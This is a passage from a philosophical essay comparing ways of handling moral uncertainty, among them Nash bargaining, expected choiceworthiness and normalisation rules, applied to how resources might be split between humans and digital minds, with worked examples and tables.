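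If bargaining starts from the lottery instead, the effect is even more abrupt. Humans would win the lottery with 50% probability, because the two views on which humans should get everything have 50% credence between them. Any guaranteed share below 50% is worse than the lottery on the linear human-centred view, and any share above 50% is worse on the impartial view, so only a guaranteed share of exactly 50% is no worse than the lottery on all three views. This holds even if the linear human-centred view has only 1% credence, so the first percentage point of credence in it raises the human share from 0.33% to 50%.

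At that share, neither linear view gains anything over the lottery, so the product is zero. It is also zero for every other option that all three views accept, so we have to rely on efficiency to select the guaranteed 50%. Greaves points out a similar failure when someone has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. Such a theory never gains from a deal, so the product is zero for every option and the formula can't rank them.

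Leaving out the indifferent theory would solve the problem but create an odd discontinuity. A theory might hold that the division of resources is morally trivial, except that a larger human share is very slightly better. Because the formula doesn't depend on scale, it gives this theory as much influence as one with the same credence on which the division is the most important decision in history. If the slight preference vanished, the theory would have no influence.

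### When a coin toss is as good as a compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to how the formula treats lotteries. With two linear views at p = 50%, dividing everything equally gives each view 50% of its maximum. Tossing a coin to decide whether humans or digital minds get everything also gives each view 50% of its maximum in expectation, so the formula rates the two options as equally good.

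Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole amount. Lloyd isn't sure that he shares this intuition, and Kaczmarek and colleagues report that they disagree among themselves about randomising a life-or-death choice. One defence of tossing a coin is that if many donors did it, the total would still split fairly evenly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors. The defence also doesn't work for a one-off decision, such as settling the future of the universe, because there would be no other coin tosses to balance out the result.

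A rule that ties go to the guaranteed split would help only with exact ties. At p = 50%, the formula also ranks the coin toss, which is certain to leave one side with nothing, above a guaranteed split of 80% for humans and 20% for digital minds. The product is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.4 for the 80/20 split.

The reason is that the formula averages over coin tosses and other factual uncertainty before it takes logarithms. It works out the expected gain on each theory, takes the logarithm of each gain, and averages the logarithms using the credences as weights. Logarithms penalise low values, so the formula is cautious about leaving any theory with a small expected gain, but not about how a coin lands. Greaves notes that intuitions in favour of hedging are just as strong when the uncertainty is factual, so a method that hedges only against moral error doesn't capture them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt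 conclude that, for donors like James, either value isn't linear in money, in which case maximising expected choiceworthiness can also recommend a split, or splitting isn't really better.

The objection is weaker in the base case. A coin toss for everything has a product of 0.5 at p = 50%, compared with 0.997 for a human share of 0.33%. The coin toss scores much lower because a saturating view already ranks guaranteed shares above gambles. The objection is strong again with any substantial credence in the linear human-centred view, since the bargaining is then mostly between linear views.

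The same feature makes the formula violate Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence implies that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them can't be better than both. When bargaining between linear views starts from the worst splits, giving humans everything and giving them nothing tie at a product of zero. A coin toss between them has a product of 0.5 at p = 50%, so it beats both. If the coin came up for humans but nobody had yet distributed the resources, the formula would rank tossing it again above giving humans everything.

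Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the way this method violates the axioms, by treating coin tosses as compromises, counts against it. They don't count the violation itself as an objection, because any method that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness has to violate at least one of the axioms.

### Low credence and extreme outcomes

Nash bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness because its result doesn't depend on the scale of each theory's values. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can still determine the outcome if the disagreement point is bad enough for the opposing theory.

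Suppose both views are linear and you have 99% credence in the human-centred view. If each view's disagreement point is its worst split, humans get 99% of everything. Now suppose instead that a breakdown in talks would lead to the torture of every human. On the impartial view, this is as bad as giving humans everything, but on the human-centred view it is far worse than giving humans nothing. The bargain then gives humans much less, because the human-centred view favours large concessions to avoid a breakdown. If that view places torture 100 times as far below h = 0 as h = 0 is below h = 1, the solution is h = 0. Digital minds get everything, although you have only 1% credence in the view that recommends this. The same happens whenever the ratio is at least 99, which equals the odds in favour of the human-centred view.

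We would expect this result in real bargaining, where a party that desperately needs a deal gets poor terms, but it is hard to see why that should decide which moral view to act on. Using the worst splits as the disagreement point rules this result out. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling disagreement point, so they can't say how often such cases would arise in practice. They also leave open whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

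In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked Nash bargaining below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Besides the problem with lotteries, they objected that the result can depend on whether one treats several choices separately or together. They thought the best argument against their ranking was that bargaining is more resistant to fanaticism. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they are more neutral and call it "an open question" which of the two approaches is superior. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend bargaining, quote the 2024 version's conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

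### Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival solution

These verdicts concern only Nash's solution, and Greaves says it would be interesting to know whether other bargaining rules behave differently. In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that this rule, like Nash's solution, gives the same answer however we scale each theory's values.

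With the worst splits as the disagreement point, the rule selects the human share at which both views reach the same percentage of their maximum. That share is 0.33% in the base case, 3.7% on the power curve and 50% if both views are linear. The standard rule has no exponents to weight the views by credence, so a philosopher with 1% credence in the human-centred view would choose the same human share as one with 99%.

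Credence can still affect the split through the disagreement point. In the base case, if bargaining starts from the lottery, the rule gives humans about 0.11%, 0.33% and 1.0% at p = 10%, 50% and 90%. Nash's weighted formula gives nearly the same shares when bargaining starts from the worst splits.

The two solutions differ on whether removing options that wouldn't have been chosen can change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's fourth condition, under which it can't, with one called monotonicity. Roughly, this requires that if new options let one side achieve more at every level of value for the other, the first side shouldn't end up with less. For example, suppose both views are linear, p = 50%, and a treaty rules out any human share above 50%. If the disagreement point stays the same, Nash's solution remains 50%, because the treaty removes only options that wouldn't have been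 chosen. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, the human share falls to one-third, because humans can now get at most half of everything. Humans and digital minds then each get two-thirds of the most they could.

Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the best outcome a view could possibly get should affect what it does get. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that it might, because bargainers adjust their aspirations to what is achievable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is about as plausible for moral theories as for people.

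## Maximising expected value on a shared scale of welfare

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same human share whatever units we use for each view's values. Maximising expected choiceworthiness depends on the units, because it weights each view's score for an option by our credence in that view and then adds the weighted scores. The sum makes sense only if a unit on one view's scale is worth as much as a unit on the other's.

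*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) notes that many people treat maximising expected value as the default but few have argued for it. The main argument is that we already handle uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that it's wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might need to spend a lot on finding out which kind she had before ordering lunch, which seems bizarre.

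It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary truths, though some object to this. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been different either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

### Finding a scale in what the views share

The most direct way to compare the human-centred and impartial views is to assume that both give a human life the same value. The impartial view also counts digital lives, and values them the same as human lives with equal well-being.

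Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends comparisons of this kind with the case of Clara, who is certain that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty matters too. On the theory that values both, some amount of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, so she can use that amount as the unit of beauty. If p is her credence that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty. Clara can take the exchange rate from the theories themselves, because pleasure has the same value on both and one of them relates pleasure to beauty.

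An example from MacAskill and colleagues is closer to the human and digital case. One version of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. A world with 100 humans and no animals is worth 100 on both versions. If 800 animals are added, it is still worth 100 on the first version but 500 on the second. Anyone who moved from the first to the second would think more was at stake than she had realised.

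### The human share in the base case

Let giving everything to humans be worth 1 on both views, and let V be the impartial value of giving everything to digital minds, in the same units. The expected value of a human share h is then

u_H + (1 − p)V(1 − h)

We don't multiply the first term by p, because both views include it. For this term to be the same under both views, the impartial view has to value human resources using the saturating curve u_H, rather than linearly as in the base case.

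At the best share, a little more for humans gains as much as it costs. The gain per unit of resources is k(1 + k) / (h + k)² and the cost is (1 − p)V. Making them equal gives

h = √(k(1 + k) / ((1 − p)V)) − k

If this is negative, the best human share is zero. With k = 1/90,000, these are some illustrative results:

| Value of V | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
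| 1,000 | 0.010% | 0.014% | 0.032% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0024% | 0.0036% | 0.0094% | 0.032% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0022% |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top left result is Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%. On this method, that share is best when (1 − p)V is about 900.

The human share reaches zero because even the first resources humans receive have limited value. On the base-case curve, those first resources are worth 90,001 times as much to humans per unit as resources are on average. Humans therefore get nothing once (1 − p)V reaches 90,001, which happens when V is about 180,000 at p = 50% and about nine million at p = 99%. At that higher V, a 1% credence in the impartial view is enough to leave humans with nothing.

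Suppose V is ten million and p is 99%. Taking the last 0.01% of resources from humans adds 1,000 on the impartial view, or 10 after multiplying by the 1% credence. It also subtracts 0.9 on both views. The rule recommends it, although the decision-maker is 99% sure that it destroys nearly everything of value.

Even a figure as high as nine million follows from quite modest assumptions. In the earlier energy example, digital minds were 120 times as efficient as humans. If that ratio holds even for the first humans, V is 120 × 90,001, or about 10.8 million. Humans then get nothing unless the credence in the impartial view is below 1 in 120. By contrast, V = 1,000 implies that the first humans use resources far more efficiently than digital minds. Even someone certain of the impartial view would then reserve 0.0094% for humans.

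If human value is linear on both views, humans get everything when (1 − p)V is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. With V = 120, the threshold is again a 1 in 120 credence in the impartial view. Nash bargaining between linear views, with each view's worst split as the disagreement point, would give humans a share of h = p.

### Why large populations tend to win

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that the same thing happens more generally when people are unsure how to value larger populations. The total view adds up everyone's well-being. Rival views use average well-being, give less and less weight to additional people, or count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. As the number of possible people grows, expected value comes to favour whatever the total view favours, even if the decision-maker has very little credence in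 that view. The stakes on the total view stay large or grow without limit, while the opposing stakes on the other views shrink or stay within a limit. Similarly, in the base case V can be as large as we like, but no more than 1 is at stake on the human-centred view.

Greaves and Ord also estimate whether this would happen with realistic numbers. Suppose that people alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people each century, about 10,000 future generations are at stake. The expected gain is a tenth of one generation's well-being, and the sacrifice is a thousandth. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only present people opposes it, so the total view prevails even if credence in it is only about 1%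 of the credence in its rival. When they consider a future in which humanity settles 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million.

These ratios assume that the well-being of people alive today is worth the same on both views. Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off" if we instead compare theories by the structure of their values, as range or variance methods do.

The view that wins may differ slightly from the total view. On "critical level" views, a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some level. Having 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level view has the same effect as having 50% credence in a view with a critical level a fifth as high. If digital minds were only barely happy, their well-being could fall below this blended level, and a large population of them would then be a reason against giving them resources.

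Greaves and Ord rank only outcomes, so someone could accept that h = 0 is best in expectation and still think it would be wrong to take resources that belong to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom cite this work when they discuss moral uncertainty about creating new lives. They think this uncertainty could lead someone to act against her best guess about what is right, either by giving super-beneficiaries everything or, more plausibly, by setting something aside for humans. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on a shared scale easily produces the first result but rarely the second.

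Suppose digital minds are r times as efficient as the first humans. The impartial view favours h = 0 once r reaches 1, and maximising expected value favours it once r reaches 1 / (1 − p). If someone thinks the impartial view is probably right, 1 − p is above 50%, so her threshold is below 2. She would set something aside for humans, contrary to her best guess, only if r were between 1 and 2. With digital minds 120 times as efficient, anyone who shares Shulman and Bostrom's preference needs a different method or a different way of comparing the views.

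### Should we accept fanaticism?

A 1% credence is not especially small, but under this formula any credence above zero in the impartial view can leave humans with nothing if V is large enough. If V were slightly more than 90 trillion, a credence of one in a billion would be enough. Nash bargaining is less prone to this kind of fanaticism.

Infinite stakes make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is therefore minus infinity, so if he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he should let the ten people die.

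Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggests accepting such conclusions, however counterintuitive. He also suggests that it might be irrational to have more than an infinitesimal credence in theories like these. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. If Doug had zero credence, no evidence could change his mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence that it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten people. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected value is undefined. Choosing the human share could raise the same problem if someone had a little credence both that letting humanity die out is infinitely wrong and that withholding anything from super-beneficiaries is infinitely wrong.

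MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem. For example, we should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way of handling this either. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty as well.

The case for accepting the verdicts of low-credence theories is stronger when the stakes are finite. Greaves and Ord point out that people sensibly insure their homes although the chance of a claim is well under 1%. They contrast this with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises you any amount of future benefit in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to deliver, he can name a benefit large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. That seems absurd, so Greaves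 and Ord think we may have to modify expected value for tiny probabilities of vast stakes. But they think everyone should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or its close relatives, so the realistic cases they consider are more like insurance than like the mugging.

Greaves and Ord also say the total view overturns only mild preferences in those cases. Most people already think human extinction would be very bad. The base case is harder to accept, because even if the credence is as high as 1%, leaving humans with nothing overturns a very strong preference. Greaves and Ord don't argue against readers who reject expected value because of such results, but they say rejecting it is the only way to avoid those results.

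The alternatives also have drawbacks, as Beckstead's trilemma of recklessness, timidity and intransitivity shows. Suppose you are certain to get a good future, and someone offers to swap it for a 90% chance of a future a thousand times better, with nothing otherwise. You accept, and they keep offering new trades, each of which multiplies the value by a thousand and the chance of success by 0.9. Each trade looks attractive, but after 44 of them your chance of getting anything is below 1%, and more trades can make it as small as you like.

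If you think the final gamble is better than the certainty you started with, you are reckless. If you refuse one of the trades, you are timid, because you give up a gain, however large, to avoid a small drop in probability. Otherwise, you think each trade is an improvement but the final gamble is worse than the starting point. Your preferences are then intransitive, so you could be led step by step from a better prospect to a worse one.

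Maximising expected value is reckless in this sense unless there is a limit on value. MacAskill and colleagues describe a limit as the standard response, but object that it makes choices depend oddly on past events and leads to bizarre recommendations near the limit. Suppose digital minds can add at most 100,000 units of value in the base case. If V = 100,000 and p = 50%, the human share is about 0.0004%. If digital minds become 100 times as efficient, they reach the limit with 1% of the resources, and humans get the other 99%. A gradual limit would make the change less abrupt, but extra resources for digital minds would still add less value as those minds approached the limit.

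### Following only the most credible theory

My Favourite Theory avoids fanaticism by ignoring every theory except the most credible one, so it doesn't need to compare value between theories. With p = 99% and V = 10 million, it allocates all resources to humans, while maximising expected choiceworthiness allocates them all to digital minds.

But following only the favourite theory gives poor results when credence is spread across many theories. Greaves and Ord note that if the favourite theory has only 10% credence, this rule could select an option that the decision-maker is 90% sure is much worse than another. The result also depends on how we count theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, treat two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree.

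MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost any difference of detail would then create a new theory. To adapt their example, suppose someone has 98% credence in the human-centred view, divided equally among 98 slightly different values of k, and 2% credence in a single impartial view. Each human-centred version has only 1%, so the impartial view is her favourite, and humans get nothing.

She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which here means giving humans everything. This no longer depends on how she counts theories, but it ignores how much is at stake on each. It also rules out any compromise that no theory ranks best. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has 50% credence that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should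 choose the third, even though she is certain that it's wrong. Reserving a small share for humans could be a compromise of the same kind.

### When the views share too little

Sceptics deny that we can compare value across theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the worry with population A, which has four people with a well-being of 50 each, and population B, which has sixteen people with 25 each. B is better by 200 on the total view, and A is better by 25 on the average view. With equal credence in each view, B seems to have the higher expected value. But if we multiply all the average view's values by a million, A has the higher expected value, although rescaling leaves the average view unchanged.

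A related objection is that even natural-looking comparisons lead to absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues quote Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total well-being counts the same as a unit of average well-being, maximising expected value favours the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden concludes that no common unit for these two theories solves the problem.

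These cases show at most that some comparisons fail. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it makes sense to say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have the same rights as humans than if they don't. Tarsney adds that the hard cases give us no reason to stop comparing theories in the easy ones.

However, the base case works only if both views value human resources along the same curve. If the impartial view is linear in human resources, as before, the views no longer agree about the size of each gain for humans. With V = 1,000 and p = 50%, the human share is 0.0094% if we assume that giving humans everything is worth the same on both views, and zero if we assume instead that the first resources humans receive are worth the same on both.

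Tarsney discusses a similar difficulty. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. Compared with utilitarianism, the second theory might give more weight to the badly off or less weight to everyone else. Tarsney thinks she should look at the reasons behind the theory. If the reason is that deprivation is a harm beyond the unhappiness it causes, the badly off count for more. If the theory includes no reason for the extra weight, she may still be able to make a rough comparison. For example, the interests of the badly off might count for between one and two times as much as on utilitarianism, which is enough to settle many choices.

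How someone comes to hold the impartial view can also matter. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who used to value her family and friends more than strangers. She might come to value everyone equally because she decides relationships add no value, or because she decides she has a morally important relationship with everybody. The two resulting theories rank all options in the same way, but more is at stake under the second theory.

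Similarly, someone might think that fellowship with other humans makes their well-being count ten times as much. If she decided that fellowship has no moral weight, human lives would be worth a tenth of what she had thought. If she decided instead that digital minds are fellows too, human lives would keep their value and digital lives would also count ten times as much. At p = 50%, with V measured on the impartial view, the human share would fall to zero at a V of about 990,000 in the first case and about 180,000 in the second. MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two distinct theories and would have her split her credence between them.

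Even two theories that value pleasure may not give it the same value. Tarsney notes that Clara might believe that pleasure alone matters if there are objective moral facts, but that if there are none, morality consists of pursuing whatever people value, including beauty. She would then have no obvious reason to think that a unit of pleasure is worth the same in both cases. Someone who accepts the impartial view as an objective truth and the human-centred view as an expression of loyalty would have the same problem.

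*Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) argues that whether a comparison of value between moral views is justified depends on the source of the uncertainty. In one example, a man doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't decide whether to trust W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. Even if both philosophers had left exact numerical functions, he would have no reason to think they used the same unit. In another, a woman has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She values eating the fish at 1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it matters as much as human suffering, and avoiding the fish at −1 either way. She chose one unit for all these numbers, so she can average them. If she gives each possibility equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, so she should avoid it. By the same reasoning, someone with conflicting intuitions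 about how much digital well-being counts can compare the views she is considering more easily than someone torn between two philosophers' books.

Where comparison isn't possible, Tarsney tentatively suggests grouping theories into "comparability classes" that share enough content to be compared. The decision-maker would maximise expected value within each class and choose between classes by some other rule, such as following her best guess. If human-centred views belong to one class and impartial views to another, the more credible class determines the whole split under the best-guess rule. In the base case, humans would get everything at p = 51% and, if digital minds are more efficient than even the first humans, nothing at p = 49%.

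## Putting the views on a common scale by range or variance

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale, and two moral views may have too little in common to provide one. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give two sixteen-year-olds nine more years each, and that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. Saving the second patient adds 9 on the utilitarian view (25 − 16) and 1 on the prioritarian view (5 − 4). If we assume that this rescue matters equally on both theories, one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. But if both patients were 64, the same assumption would make it worth about 17, and we have no better reason to base the exchange rate on one rescue than on the other.

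Normalisation sets the scale by convention instead, by making a statistic such as the range equal for every theory.

### Lockhart's range rule and its rivals

Ted Lockhart proposed a simple version in 2000. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, each theory's best available option counts as equally good, and each theory's worst counts as equally bad. The exception is that a theory on which all the options are equally good has no effect on the choice.

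In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, three options score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another. If both theories have 50% credence, adding the raw scores favours the third option, but only because the second theory's scores are larger. Lockhart's rule divides those scores by ten so that both theories range from 0 to 10. The totals become 10, 18 and 10, and the second option, the compromise, wins.

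Lockhart defends the rule by analogy with democracy, where every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that the choice of statistic is arbitrary, since we could just as well equalise the distance between the average option and the best one. Amartya Sen made a similar point in 1970 about comparing people's preferences. He thought that giving everyone's worst option 0 and making each person's scores add up to 1 was as symmetrical as giving the worst option 0 and the best option 1.

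*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six rules, each of which equalises a different statistic:

- **Range:** the best score minus the worst.
- **Max-mean:** the best score minus the average. This is Sepielli's example.
- **Mean-min:** the average score minus the worst. Sen's example amounts to this when every person is scoring the same number of options.
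- **Variance:** the average squared distance from the average score. Equalising it also equalises the standard deviation, which is its square root.
- **Median deviation:** the average distance from the median score.
- **Mean difference:** the average gap between two options picked at random.

### The argument from equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose between these rules. They judge each rule by the principle of equal say, which is that theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over decisions.

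On a "top-heavy" theory, most options are about equally good and a few are terrible. On a "bottom-heavy" theory, the few exceptions are wonderful instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to give either kind more influence, but max-mean favours top-heavy theories and mean-min favours bottom-heavy ones.

The range rule treats these mirror images alike but fails in another case. Suppose a woman has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that divides options into permissible and impermissible, with almost no distinctions inside each group. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under the range rule, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so she shouldn't lie, even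 if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Variance, median deviation and mean difference all give the absolutist theory less weight, because so many of its options are at one extreme or the other.

Examples like these don't settle the choice between the remaining three rules, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments. One measures a theory's influence by its distance from the diagonal on a graph that plots its score for option A against its score for option B. A theory on the diagonal scores A and B equally and never affects the choice. The further a theory lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is five times as far away as one with scores of 3 and 4, so giving them equal influence would require multiplying the second theory's scores by five relative to the first's.

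The same idea works with more options, each of which adds a dimension to the graph. A theory's straight-line distance to the nearest theory with uniform scores is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equalising this distance means equalising variance. Adding up the distances along each axis instead leads to median deviation, and counting only the largest leads to range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues like straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously the right choice.

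Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Instead of one more vote, they consider a tiny increase in the credence of one theory:

1. A tiny increase can change the decision only if two options were almost tied for first place. The chance that it tips the decision from B to A is proportional to how much better A is than B on that theory.
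2. Averaged over all pairs of options, this chance is proportional to the mean difference. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, we should therefore equalise mean difference.
3. Being decisive matters more when the gap between the options is large. Multiplying the chance by the gap gives the expected gain, which is proportional to the gap squared.
4. The average squared gap between two options is proportional to the variance. If equal say means an equal expected gain, we should equalise variance.

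Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the gain as well as the chance. Measuring the gain requires the scale that the rule is supposed to provide, which looks circular. They therefore require the same rescaled scores for making the decision and measuring the gain, and prove that only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

The proof makes several assumptions about what we know before assigning credences. Apart from technical conditions that keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite, there are three:

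- Relabelling the options makes no difference to the probabilities.
- Almost no pattern of overall scores is ruled out in advance.
- Whether one option is available is independent of which others are.

These assumptions fit a list of unrelated options better than a set of human shares. On almost any view, a human share of 10% is about as good as 11%, so we can't swap the labels "11%" and "90%" without changing what we expect. Availability isn't independent either, because a law that rules out a human share of 60% would probably rule out 61% too. The variance rule might still be reasonable here, but this proof doesn't establish that.

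Some people may also doubt that theories deserve equal say. We can't be unfair to a theory as we can to a person, and if little is at stake according to a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But they think it can help when there is no fact about how theories compare, or when someone knows the true comparison but wants to stop high-stakes theories from dominating. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal say only for theories that can't be compared.

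This matters for the human share because normalisation does not account for how efficient digital minds are. If someone thinks a human life has the same value on both views, she already has a common scale, and maximising expected value on it can leave humans with nothing. To get a positive human share from normalisation, she would have to set aside that comparison even though she believes it.

### The human share under each rule

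To apply these rules to the base case, divide each view's values by its spread, meaning whichever statistic the rule equalises. The best human share then maximises

p × u_H / s_H + (1 − p) × u_I / s_I

where s_H and s_I are the spreads of the human-centred and impartial views. Giving humans slightly more adds p × k(1 + k) / (s_H(h + k)²) per unit of resources and subtracts (1 − p) / s_I. At the best share these are equal. If w is the impartial view's spread divided by the human-centred view's, so w = s_I / s_H, this gives

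h = √(w × k(1 + k) × p / (1 − p)) − k

A larger w means a larger human share. To calculate w, we also have to decide which options to include. As an illustration, these results include every human share from 0 to 1, spread evenly:

| Rule | w | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.71% |
| Range | 1 | 0.11% | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| Variance | 87 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
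| Mean difference | 1,600 | 4.4% | 13% | 40% |
| Median deviation | 2,200 | 5.3% | 16% | 47% |
| Max-mean | 4,300 | 7.3% | 22% | 66% |

Raising p from 10% to 90% multiplies the human share by about nine, but changing the normalisation rule from mean-min to max-mean multiplies it by more than 90.

The range rule gives almost the same shares as Nash bargaining from the worst splits. This is because both views are close to their maximum at these shares, and adding values penalises small shortfalls in nearly the same way as multiplying them.

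### Why a saturating view gains weight

In the base case, almost all options score close to the maximum on the human-centred view. When options are spread evenly over the human share h, 99% of them give humans more than 1% of resources, and all of those achieve at least 99.9% of the human-centred maximum. Only a few options with tiny human shares are much worse, so the standard deviation of human-centred values is only about 0.0033, compared with 0.29 for impartial values.

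Dividing by such a small number magnifies every difference on the human-centred view. After variance normalisation, the gap between humans having nothing and having everything is 300 standard deviations on that view, while the gap between the two extremes on the impartial view is only about 3.5. The human-centred view therefore has 87 times as much weight as it does under the range rule.

Normalising by variance gives a view extra weight if almost any split would satisfy it. At p = 50%, replacing range with variance raises the human share from 0.33% to 3.1%. This is only 0.3 percentage points better on the human-centred view and 2.8 points worse on the impartial view. A defender of equal say could reply that, without this extra weight, the human-centred view would have little influence over most choices between shares. But that is because little is at stake for humans in most of those choices,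 and it isn't clear why we should compensate for it.

Median deviation and mean difference magnify the human-centred view even more than variance does. Variance squares each distance, so the few very bad options increase the spread a lot, while the other two rules count distances only in proportion to their size. Max-mean measures the distance from an average option to the best, which is 0.00012 on the human-centred view. Mean-min measures the distance from the worst option to an average one, which is almost the full range.

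The effect doesn't depend on the exact base-case curve. On the power curve, the range rule gives a human share of 1.1% at p = 50% and the variance rule gives 29%.

### Which options count

The evenly spread options were an arbitrary choice, and variance is very sensitive to it. These illustrative results all use the variance rule and p = 50%. In each row, the listed options determine the weights of the two views, and we then use those weights to choose from all possible shares:

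| Options used to measure the spread | w | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shares, spread evenly over h | 87 | 3.1% |
| Shulman and Bostrom's three policies | 1.05 | 0.34% |
| The three policies and mass digital suffering | 11 | 1.1% |
| Shares from 10⁻⁸ to 1, spread evenly over log h | 0.37 | 0.20% |

The best and worst of the three policies are far apart on both views, so the spreads are similar and the result is close to the range rule's.

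The third row adds a future in which humans do well but huge numbers of digital minds suffer. It scores 0.9 on the human-centred view and −10 on the impartial view. Nobody would choose it, because policy (C) is just as good for humans and much better for digital minds. But adding it makes the impartial view's spread about ten times as large, which reduces the weight of every other difference on that view, so the human share more than triples. The doomsday button in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment had the same effect on a simulated agent.

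Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this problem using their example of a grant-maker who receives a fourth, pointless proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. In their numbers, the four proposals score 10, 20, 15 and −50 on a utilitarianism that counts all species, and 10, 0, 9 and 0 on one that counts only humans. If we give the two theories equal credence and leave out the rat proposal, the third proposal, to eradicate a disease, wins under both range and variance normalisation. Adding the rat proposal changes the winner under both to the first proposal, to give cash to poor communities.

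As with the disagreement point in Nash bargaining, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread over efficient options only. This excludes the rats and the mass suffering, so the human share returns to 0.34%. But it doesn't determine how to space the remaining options, because every human share is efficient in the base case, whether we spread the shares evenly over h or over log h.

Spacing the options evenly over log h puts as many of them between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 10% and 100%. Many options then have tiny human shares, where human-centred value varies a lot and impartial value hardly changes. The human-centred view now has the larger spread, so it loses weight instead of gaining it. Someone who sees the problem as choosing a percentage might find even spacing over h natural, while someone unsure whether humans need one galaxy or a billion might prefer log h. This choice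 alone changes the human share by a factor of about 15.

The range rule depends on the extremes, though not on how the options are spaced. Suppose a treaty rules out any option that gives humans less than 0.01% of resources. Human-centred values now run only from 0.9 to 1, and the rule stretches that range to match the impartial view's. At p = 50%, the human share rises from 0.33% to about 1.1%, even though the rule would not have chosen any of the options the treaty removed.

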